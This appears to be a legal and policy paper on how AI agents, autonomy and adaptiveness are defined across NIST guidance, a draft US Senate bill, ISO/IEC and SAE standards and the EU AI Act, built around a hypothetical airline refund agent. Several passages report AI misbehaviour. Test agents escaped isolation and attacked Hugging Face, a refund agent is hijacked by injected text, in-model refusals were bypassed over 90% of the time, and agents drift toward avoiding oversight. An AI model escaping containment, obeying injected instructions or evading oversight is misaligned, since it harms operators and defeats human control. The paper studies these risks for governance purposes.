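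NIST allows that control may be split between companies. It asks what documentation model developers could give to the companies that build agents on their models, and how risks vary with the model, the scaffold, the tools and where the agent is deployed. It also asks whether anyone has working methods for reversing an agent's unwanted actions, which for the airline would mean getting its €1,600 back.

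### What the commenters replied

NIST summarised the replies in May 2026 in report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents pose new security threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. The report summarises opinion and creates no duties.

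*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's outside review of the filings, reports that commenters distinguished agents from chatbots and traditional software because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many autonomous steps at machine speed. The consultancy BCG argued that the security question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. Several filings, including those of Perplexity and CrowdStrike, held that defences inside the model are not enough and called for at least one layer of fixed rules outside it. Others cited attacks that got past the defences more than 90% of the time. These attacks are good evidence that a model's refusals are an unreliable control, but weaker evidence about what makes something an agent. A model can have a fault that needs a safeguard outside it, whether agency belongs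 to the model, the scaffold or the deployed system.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told NIST that the "capacity for autonomous action, rather than the underlying model itself" distinguishes agents from conventional AI applications (FDD, 2026). This explains why a chatbot and an agent can share a model. It does not separate agents from ordinary automation, because a program that pays the same bill every month also acts without anyone's approval. To make that distinction, a definition must also refer to the model, as NIST's does.

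*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, defines agents as planning and executing actions "with minimal human oversight". Read strictly, this definition would no longer cover the airline's software if a clerk approved each payment. Excluding the software from security guidance would be a mistake, because the clerk's approval is one of the safeguards that needs testing.

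### Other federal texts on agents

NIST does not use one definition throughout its work. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may access. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026) describes AI agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". This definition requires neither a generative model nor a scaffold, so a scheduled program that pays monthly bills might meet it. The breadth suits the project's purpose, because a payment service that receives a refund request must identify which program sent it and on whose authority, and must keep a record that nobody can later deny, whatever technology produced the request. NIST staff have continued this work in a series of posts that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,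 2026).

The word "autonomously" can also refer to how long an agent works. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the same month, reports that agents "can now work autonomously for hours". The refund agent would score low on that measure because it can settle a claim in seconds, even though it may need no approval for anything it does. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols and research into security and identity, but imposes no requirements.

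In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Like NIST's earlier description, it describes agents as combining a generative model with scaffolding software, but now they only "typically" have these parts. Its definition no longer mentions planning and covers systems that interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously execute actions towards a specified goal.

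The guidance also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a dishonest customer hides text in a message that tricks the refund agent into paying five times, the agencies would treat those payments as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. If a timeout causes the same five payments, nobody directed the extra four. They could be a control incident if the airline's policies implied one payment per claim and the loss was significant enough. The agent's autonomy and the airline's loss are the same in both cases, but the definition separates them because an attack calls for a defence against outsiders, while an uninstructed action calls for better control of the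 agent.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. It announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. NIST is also seeking comments until December 18 on a draft vocabulary of attacks on agentic systems, according to its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

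### The AI AGENT Act's "custodial user agent"

Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), bases its central definition on permission. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year.

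The bill would give users the right to appoint such agents and require platforms to admit them on fair terms. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) says the bill aims to stop platforms from steering users towards their own agents and shutting out competitors. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, adds that agents would have to act in users' best interests.

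Warner has in mind agents that plan and use tools, but the draft definition does not require planning, tool use, a model or any degree of autonomy, and it leaves "agent" undefined. The draft borrows the definition of AI from section 9401(3) but does not use the term in its definition of a custodial user agent. A script that cancels subscriptions under fixed rules could qualify if its user had authorised it properly. The airline's refund agent would not, because it acts for the airline. A traveller's own assistant, claiming the €400 through a large travel site, could be a custodial user agent, though the software it negotiated with would not be.

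The definition also leaves out agents that nobody authorised. Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill. No user had authorised those agents to act on Hugging Face, so they would not have been custodial user agents. The attack is much closer to what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident.

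The draft places duties directly on the software agents it covers. A custodial user agent must keep records of its actions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". Because software cannot pay a fine, the draft also places duties on the provider, meaning whoever operates or offers the agent. A company that only supplies the underlying model is not a provider. Providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply.

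The draft is less clear on when an agent's conduct counts against its provider. One provision lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent "has violated" a duty, which suggests a single violation is enough. Another attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". If a shopping agent paid for the same order five times because of one timeout, the FTC and the provider could reasonably disagree about whether that was a pattern.

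A rule against passing on authority could matter more. An agent may not transfer the authority a user has given it to an AI system that another entity operates, unless the user has specifically agreed and the recipient accepts the same duties. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all widely used agents run on models from a few companies. If calling another company's hosted model counts as a transfer, most providers would need specific consent for their product to work at all, and model developers would take on the agent's duties. The draft does not say so, but the better reading is probably that the call passes on data and not authority, because the scaffold keeps the user's credentials and carries out the action.

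S. 5051 is pending in the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Even if enacted, the bill would not settle when an agent's purchase binds the user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking far more expensive than expected. The user authorised the agent, which is all the bill's definition requires, but may not have authorised that booking.

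## Autonomy in technical standards and level scales

Engineering standards also define autonomy, and their definitions conflict with the legal ones and with each other. The strictest is in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the international standard vocabulary for AI. Under this standard, a system has autonomy only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight.

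### Autonomy and automation in ISO/IEC 22989

The standard uses "automation" for what most laws call autonomy. A system is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The opposite of autonomy is "heteronomy", which means being constrained by outside intervention, control or oversight. Clause 5.13 grades automation in six levels, treats all six as heteronomous, and places autonomy above them.

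| Level | Meaning | A matching refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | An operator fully controls the system | A clerk works out and enters each refund |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator | It calculates the amount for the clerk |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, under outside control | It fills in the payment form and the clerk directs the rest |
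| Conditional automation | The system does the work while someone stands ready to take over | It pays, and an employee is on call for problems |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without intervention | It settles simple claims and leaves disputes to clerks |
| Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without intervention | It settles every claim |
| Autonomy | The system can change its own domain of use or goal | It stops settling claims and starts trading in airline seats, unprompted |

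The refund agent can reach full automation but has no autonomy in this sense. Any intermediate steps it generates serve the goal the airline set. Paying five times was a bad way to pursue that goal, not a new goal. A customer who hid instructions in a message might divert the agent to another purpose, but that would be outside intervention.

The word "intended" makes the definition hard to apply in some cases, because a system can leave its intended domain of use but can hardly change what its makers intended. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face clearly left theirs. If that counts as "modifying" the domain, the agents had autonomy, and a developer may not learn that a system has autonomy until containment fails. If it does not count, the agents were merely automated, which seems an inadequate description of what they did.

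ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The definition therefore requires neither autonomy nor a trained model. It arguably covers a spam filter that works from a list of forbidden words, but it excludes a language model without a scaffold.

### The conflict with the AI Act

The refund agent has autonomy under the AI Act, which requires only some independence from human involvement, but not under the ISO/IEC standard. The two texts otherwise match closely. A note in the standard describes AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of automation", and the Act uses the same phrase with "autonomy" in place of "automation". Recital 12 of the Act also refers to operating "without human intervention", which is how the standard defines automation. The Act's "autonomy" therefore usually means almost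 the same thing as the standard's "automation".

The difference could still cause problems in Europe, where the standards bodies have adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a project entry from the German standards body DIN, names the responsible European committee as CEN/CLC/JTC 21, which is also drafting standards to support the AI Act. A standard cannot override the Act's definition, but engineers tend to work from standards. If a standard used the ISO/IEC vocabulary and required safeguards "in proportion to the system's autonomy", an airline could read it literally and conclude that an unsupervised refund agent needs no safeguards. The drafters can avoid this by writing "level of automation" or by defining autonomy afresh.

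A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), leaves the conflict in place. It adds terms such as "AI model", "large language model" and "prompt", but does not change clause 5.13 or the definitions of autonomy and AI agent. It defines no term for the scaffold, although it describes one job a scaffold can do, fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the international committee in charge, aimed to publish the amendment by October 26, 2026, while the listing for the European version gives March 17, 2027. The committee has also registered a second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), but has not announced its subject.

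Few other engineering texts share the ISO/IEC definition. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, points out that it contradicts definitions in which people set the goal in advance. The German academy acatech, for example, calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation. NIST's framework for unmanned vehicles likewise refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". In aviation, the British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, roughly what ISO/IEC call automation. A separate term for systems that change their own goals would be useful, since they pose a different kind of risk from systems that do an assigned job on their own, but "autonomy" was a poor choice because nearly everyone already uses it for something else.

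### Why the driving standard avoids "autonomous"

The best-known scale of automation is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, deliberately does not call these systems autonomous. Roboticists first used that word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people later used it casually for anything automated. Some people now apply it only to Level 5, others to every level, and some state laws apply it from about Level 3. In law, autonomy also means self-governance, which even the most advanced driving systems lack because they follow algorithms and users' commands.

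SAE International also objects that "autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. It prefers "cooperative" for a vehicle that relies on other entities for important functions. By that test, most AI agents are cooperative. The refund agent cannot work without a payment service, and its model usually runs on another company's servers.

ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Its standard for earth-moving machinery, listed as ISO 7334 in ISO (2025), grades "levels of automation and autonomy" together. ISO therefore has one standard that reserves "autonomy" for systems that change their goals, while its driving taxonomy rejects the term and its machinery standard grades it.

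J3016 asks who performs each part of the driving task, and under what conditions:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
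| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task, so even a Level 5 car does not set its own goal and would lack autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense.

The conditions, which SAE International calls the operational design domain, include road types, weather and speed. They are independent of the division of roles, and a description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 is incomplete without them. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore treats the levels as categories, not a ranking, and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5.

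The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of taking over, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. The level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, and a court would need other evidence to find out who did what. Levels apply to features rather than vehicles, since one car can offer cruise control at Level 1 and automated parking at Level 4.

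J3016 applies only to road vehicles, but its criteria fit the refund agent well. The agent chooses the payment and watches for the result. The airline assigned no employee to take over when confirmations stopped arriving, so the agent had to handle the failure itself, which makes it the equivalent of Level 4. When a Level 4 car is in trouble, it brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. The equivalent for the refund agent would have been to stop paying and leave the claim open, but the scaffold had no procedure for doing so.

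*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) similarly adapts the driving scale to business software. It replaces road conditions with the limits of a written policy, and the safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. At its Level 3, a system carries out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and passes anything outside its limits to a person. The refund agent acts alone but passes nothing on, so it does not meet that description. Undoing an action is also less dependable than stopping a car. Restoring the airline's database would not recover the €1,600 from the customer, who may have spent it.

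### Grading agents by the user's role

Scales of this kind are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds three approaches to grading AI agents: by the tasks the agent can perform, by its role towards the user, or by the user's role towards it.

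Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separately from its capability and environment. Their scale defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs every action, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares the planning and the work. At level 3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads. At level 4 the user is an approver who must sign off only in specified risky situations, and at level 5 an observer who can only monitor. TrustX adopts this scale and asks for stricter governance at each higher level.

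On Feng and colleagues' scale, the refund agent is at level 5 if the airline's staff only watch the payments. If a clerk must approve every payment, the agent probably drops only to level 4, because it still reads the claim, searches the records and decides the amount alone. On the OECD's scale of action autonomy, the agent with clerk approval is rated "low", the second-lowest of four levels. The ratings differ because the OECD's scale measures autonomy in one action, the payment, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures the user's part in the whole task. A regulator that wrote "level 4" or "low autonomy" into a rule would need to name the scale.

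It is also unclear who the refund agent's user is. The customer talks to it, answers its questions and may choose between a refund and a voucher, which resembles a consultant's role. The clerk only approves or observes. The scale works best for a personal assistant, where one person gives the task, supervises the work and bears the consequences. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI. If a second agent approved each refund, the first would be at level 4 with no human involved, so a low level on this scale does not guarantee human oversight.

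Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents behave, alone and in groups. Such a certificate would have to cover a particular configuration, because the autonomy level would change if the airline removed the clerk's approval, even if the model and scaffold stayed the same.

### The parallel with automated vehicles

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, uses levels to help courts decide who should pay for harm. It builds on a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues. The brief grades agents from 1 to 5 by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and outside environments they can access. It argues that liability should move towards developers as users lose control.

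The precedent is British law on self-driving vehicles. In Interface's account, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects users from civil claims. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the party that could best have prevented the harm.

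This precedent supports a five-level scale less strongly than Interface suggests. By Interface's own description, liability moves at a single threshold, when a vehicle can drive itself, and the 2024 Act requires official authorisation before the vehicle goes on the road. Nobody authorises AI agents in this way. Interface acknowledges this gap and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent. It also concedes that British roads had no such vehicles when it wrote, so there was little evidence that the scheme works. The brief is also inconsistent about where the shift should begin. In its summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at level 3, but in its main text, users remain liable up to level 3 and liability moves away from them at level 4.

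The refund agent is difficult to place because different criteria suggest different levels. It performs one narrow task with a few tools, which suggests level 1 or 2 and leaves the loss with the airline. But it also decides how to settle each claim with no employee involved, which suggests level 4 or 5 and shifts the loss towards the developers. Interface does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. "Control" is also an uncertain basis for liability, and SAE International avoids the word because it has several technical and legal meanings.

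Even a clear autonomy level would not determine how the companies that built the agent should split the loss. Interface groups the model's developer, the scaffold's supplier and anyone else who shapes the agent's functions together as "the developer", and would often hold them jointly responsible. That helps an injured outsider, who doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake. But the companies must still settle among themselves whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The airline might count as both a developer and a user, since it uses the agent and also sets its permissions.

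Interface recognizes the danger in tying liability to control. An airline could remove the clerk's approval to shed responsibility, and would then gain legally by supervising less. Interface therefore argues that users should keep a duty of care in choosing and overseeing agents, even at level 5. That is sensible, but it means the court must examine what the airline did, whatever the agent's level.

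### Which part of the agent the levels describe

| Scale | The agent pays with no approval | A clerk approves each payment | What the scale measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC | Full automation | Partial or high automation | How the deployed system and people divide the work |
| J3016, by analogy | Level 4 | Level 2 | Roles and conditions in the manufacturer's design |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 | Level 4 | The user's role, which the deployed system's settings determine |
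| Interface | 1 or 2 by task, 4 or 5 by control | 1 or 2 by task, 3 or 4 by control | The model's range, the scaffold's tools and the deployed system's checks, combined |

None of these scales measures the model alone. The same weights could be in an agent at any of Feng and colleagues' levels, and requiring a clerk's approval changes the agent's level but not its weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) tries to avoid this by grading supervision separately from autonomy, which it treats as a capability. Its six autonomy levels run from a predictable "deterministic system" to an "autopoietic" one that can modify or replicate itself. A clerk's approval would not change the refund agent's level on this scale, but the level is hard to determine because every level with unpredictable behaviour also requires transparency, and a language model is both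 unpredictable and opaque.

The scales also leave out most of the safeguards that would have prevented the duplicate refunds. A €50 cap would count as an operating condition under J3016, but it would not change the user's role. An idempotency key would leave the agent at the same level on every scale in the table. Osmond and Jego reject levels of autonomy because they regard agency as structural, and they could fairly cite this as evidence that levels are a poor guide to risk.

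## Adaptiveness and change after release

An agent can treat customers differently in April than it did in March while staying at the same level on every scale of autonomy. Legal texts call this capacity for change adaptiveness, but they differ on what has to change.

The OECD uses "adaptiveness" mainly for machine-learning systems that keep revising their models after deployment, such as speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. Recital 12 of the AI Act refers to self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change during use. In paragraph 22 of its guidelines, the European Commission adds that the adapted system may produce different results "for the same inputs". ISO/IEC use a narrower term, "continuous learning", for training that continues while a system is in operation. The OECD and ISO/IEC therefore place the change in the model, while the Commission also describes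 a change in the results.

Adaptiveness does not affect whether the Act covers a system. Article 3(1) says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Commission concludes from the word "may" that an AI system need not be able to learn after release. The Act therefore covers a trained spam filter whose weights never change. The Commission's guidelines are not quite consistent on this, because paragraph 41 excludes some systems for their limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". If "adjust" meant changing over time, adaptiveness would be a condition. It more likely means that the output varies with the input, but the Commission doesn't explain.

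### Learning without new weights

Whether an agent with fixed weights adapts when its scaffold stores notes, retrieves documents or adds tools depends on what "self-learning" means.

On a narrow reading of the EU AI Act, an agent that consults its notes does not adapt, because a neural network learns only when training changes its weights. On a broad reading, an agent adapts if the same input now gives a different result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes the broad reading and counts accumulated memory, adjustment to feedback and in-context learning (a model's use of examples and facts in its prompt) as adaptiveness. The European Commission has not taken a side. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* does not discuss memory and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

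Suppose the airline switches on its refund agent at the start of March. A customer claims €400 for a cancelled flight without attaching a receipt, and the agent asks for one. After each claim, the model writes a short note, which the scaffold stores and adds to later prompts. The receipts keep matching the booking records, and eventually one note reads "No need to ask for receipts". At the end of March, another customer sends the same message about an identical booking, and the agent pays at once, even though the model's weights have not changed.

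The notes account for the whole difference. The agent would ask for receipts again if the airline erased the notes, and a new installation given a copy of them would work without asking for receipts from its first day.

The agent's output is *f*(*m*, *n*), where *f* is the model, *m* is the customer's message and *n* is the stored notes. The Act treats adaptiveness as a property of an AI system. The system's input is *m* and the notes are inside it, so its response to *m* has changed. This holds even though, as a defender of the narrow reading can point out, *f* has not changed and the agent would have skipped the receipt on day one if someone had typed the same note into its prompt.

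Recital 128 of the Act also supports this reading. It describes systems that continue to "learn" after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that has dropped a check from its procedure fits that description whether or not its weights have changed.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One code covers systems that "learn from their environment", except those under another code that includes "Agentic AI". The exception suggests that some agents learn from their environment, but this is weak evidence because the agentic code also covers other emerging technologies.

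The broad reading still needs a limit, because a system can give different outputs for the same input without learning anything. A flight-status page gives a different answer to the same question every hour. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may respond to the same message in two ways within a minute. If an employee rewrites the refund policy that an agent retrieves, the agent will apply the new policy without having learned anything by itself. The Commission mentions different results as a possible effect of self-learning, not as a definition of it. A better test would therefore also require that the change come from the system's own operation.

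| Change during March | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Broad reading, limited to changes from the system's own operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model generates notes and the scaffold stores them | No adaptation | Adaptation | Adaptation |
| An employee rewrites the refund policy that the agent retrieves | No adaptation | Adaptation | No adaptation |
| A supplier adds a tool for issuing vouchers | No adaptation | Adaptation | No adaptation |
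| Software automatically retrains the model on the month's claims | Adaptation | Adaptation | Adaptation |

Even with this limit, it would be a stretch to count in-context learning within a single conversation as adaptiveness, as Nannini and colleagues do. Every chatbot takes earlier messages into account, so every chatbot would be adaptive and the word would distinguish very little. Memory that lasts from one customer to the next is a better criterion.

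### Substantial modification

Adaptiveness matters because a change after release can require a company to reassess its system. This rule applies to high-risk systems, mainly those with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components of products regulated under Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a conformity assessment, which Article 3 defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.

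The refund agent is probably not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, and treat them as high-risk only if a company integrates them into credit or insurance decisions. Suppose instead that the airline buys an agent of the same design to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Over a month, its notes record that recruiters rarely interview people with gaps in their employment, and the agent starts to rank such people lower.

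Under Article 3(23), this is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It is a change to the system after its release.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, that company becomes the provider of the modified system, as Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains. (The EU's product liability law has its own rule on modifications.)

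The hiring agent's new rankings could well affect compliance, since the requirements cover accuracy and the handling of bias. If they do, the case depends on what the provider planned. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Without this limit, a provider could write "the agent may learn anything from its users" and so foresee every change without assessing any. If the plan instead let the agent store notes about interview times but barred notes about which applicants recruiters prefer, an authority could check whether the agent had kept to it.

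Reading adaptiveness narrowly, so that stored notes are not learning, does not help the provider of the hiring agent and may hurt it. Article 3(23) applies to any "change to an AI system", and a change can count even if the system has learned nothing. Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example. On the narrow reading, the provider also loses the exemption that Article 43(4) gives to systems that learn, and would have to rely on the more general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). The two routes probably require much the same evidence in practice, but a provider that wants the clearer exemption should accept that its agent adapts.

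Schnurr's examples suggest that even ordinary updates are hard to classify as substantial or routine. The examples include an owner who retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, another who lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, and a vendor who replaces the underlying model. Schnurr does not classify any of these as clearly substantial or clearly routine, because the answer depends on what the initial assessment covered. For future guidance, Schnurr proposes a typology that includes new tools, data sources, scaffolding and revised prompts as well as changes to the model. A stored note works much like a revised prompt, but the system writes it rather than a person.

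That makes it hard to say who modified the hiring agent. One company's model generated the notes, another company's scaffold stored them, and the pattern recorded in them came from the airline's recruiters. If the airline counts as having made the change, it takes on a provider's duties for something none of its staff decided to do. Holding the original provider responsible for the predictable effects of its memory feature would make more sense, but Article 25 deals with modifications by others and does not address this situation.

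The condition about intended purpose also fits agents badly. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, so an agent cannot change it merely by taking up another activity. If the refund agent's notes led it to rate customers' creditworthiness before offering them a new ticket in instalments, it would be doing something on the high-risk list, although nobody had chosen that use. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act's rule on repurposing is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

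### Drift that the provider cannot trace

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Selecting tools from a documented list, retrieving documents and learning within a session are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Updating the weights on data from live use may be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. The hardest cases are what they call emergent behavioural drift, in which an agent finds new ways to use its tools, builds up memory that changes how it operates, or develops strategies for avoiding oversight.

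They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They reason that a provider must show that the system stays within the behaviour the provider assessed. A provider that cannot detect a departure from that behaviour cannot show this, and so fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release. They also argue that the EU's product rules, from which the Act takes the idea of substantial modification, treat modification as a separate event, such as a software update. Under the Commission's general guide to those rules, a modified product counts as new only if, among other things, someone makes it available or puts it into service. An agent that changes a little with every customer has no obvious moment when that happens.

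The argument is sound for agents whose changes are untraceable, since a provider cannot fulfil a duty to monitor a system it is unable to monitor. Its practical importance depends on how many agents are like that, and changes caused by stored memory are among the easier ones to trace. The scaffold can keep a dated copy of every note, and the provider can read the notes, delete them or restore an earlier set. All of this is much harder with a change in the weights. Nannini and colleagues similarly recommend regular snapshots of an agent's memory, tools and policies, with automatic alerts when its behaviour moves too far from the assessed baseline.

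The provider cannot tell how the notes affect the agent just by reading them, so it also has to run the agent on standard cases with the old notes and with the new ones. Nannini and colleagues warn that without such replays a provider cannot tell drift from the random variation of a language model. The replays must also include enough runs. Suppose the refund agent asks for a receipt in 95% of standard claims at release and in 85% after a month. In 20 runs of each version, it would ask about 19 times and 17 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 400 runs of each, the counts would be about 380 and 340, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

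This method finds drift only in situations that the provider thought to test, and it requires the provider to keep the old version of everything. If the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer replaces it, the company that built the agent may have no old version to compare with the new one. Agents that depend on one another are even harder to test. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system's risk scores feed into other systems that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. An update to the scores that was planned in advance, and is therefore permitted, can push the other systems outside the range for which their providers tested them, even though those systems have not changed. Nannini and colleagues report that validated methods for evaluating groups of agents hardly exist, so their conclusion is most persuasive for such groups.

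They also count as drift some behaviour that may not involve any change. If an agent combines two tools in a way nobody expected, the version released on the first day might have done the same in the same situation. For example, a timeout could have caused the duplicate refunds in the agent's first hour. In such a case the initial assessment was inadequate, and calling the behaviour a modification would hide that. Replaying the situation with the original notes and tools would help to show whether the agent had changed.

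### When the high-risk duties apply

"Currently" is the weakest part of the claim. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were "already binding", but the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2, 2026 at the earliest. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then postponed them, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now fixed:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
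| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if they were already on the market |

The high-risk requirements therefore do not yet keep an agent with untraceable drift off the EU market. The argument is better read as a warning to providers that plan to release such an agent after these dates. Those providers should have some guidance before then, because the amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that guidelines on substantial modification were also in preparation.

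The rule for systems already on the market may leave a gap for agents with memory. It refers to changes in "design", which probably covers the hiring agent's memory feature but not the notes that accumulate in it. If the provider releases the agent in November 2027, the agent's rankings could drift for years without triggering the high-risk duties, while replacing its model would probably trigger them at once. The provider would then have a reason to let an old agent keep changing through its notes and to delay updates, including ones that would make it safer.

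## The case for treating the model as the agent

One reason to treat the model as the agent is that its weights usually stay the same while the notes, tools and permissions around it change. If a developer trains a model to plan, persist after a failure and prefer some actions to others, the model keeps those traits in every scaffold. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* starts from much the same premise, that the most advanced AI systems get their abilities from the models at their core.

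### What training puts into the weights

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an agent's goals to its training. Pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a model no particular goal, except perhaps predicting the next token. The developer then rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it doesn't, and the model generalises something like values from these examples. The developer also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks that software can mark, such as coding problems with tests. Since no human has to mark the answers, the model can practise on vast numbers of tasks. Only correct results earn a reward, so training strengthens the model's tendency to abandon dead ends and try another approach. Arbel and colleagues think this makes models inclined to pursue objectives, not just able to do so.

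The duplicate refunds could well have come from such an inclination. When the scaffold reported an error, the model requested the payment again, although nobody at the airline had told it to retry.

There is also evidence that a model can plan without a scaffold. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. This plan covered only one line of verse, though, and an agent that works for hours also relies on its scaffold to store intermediate results.

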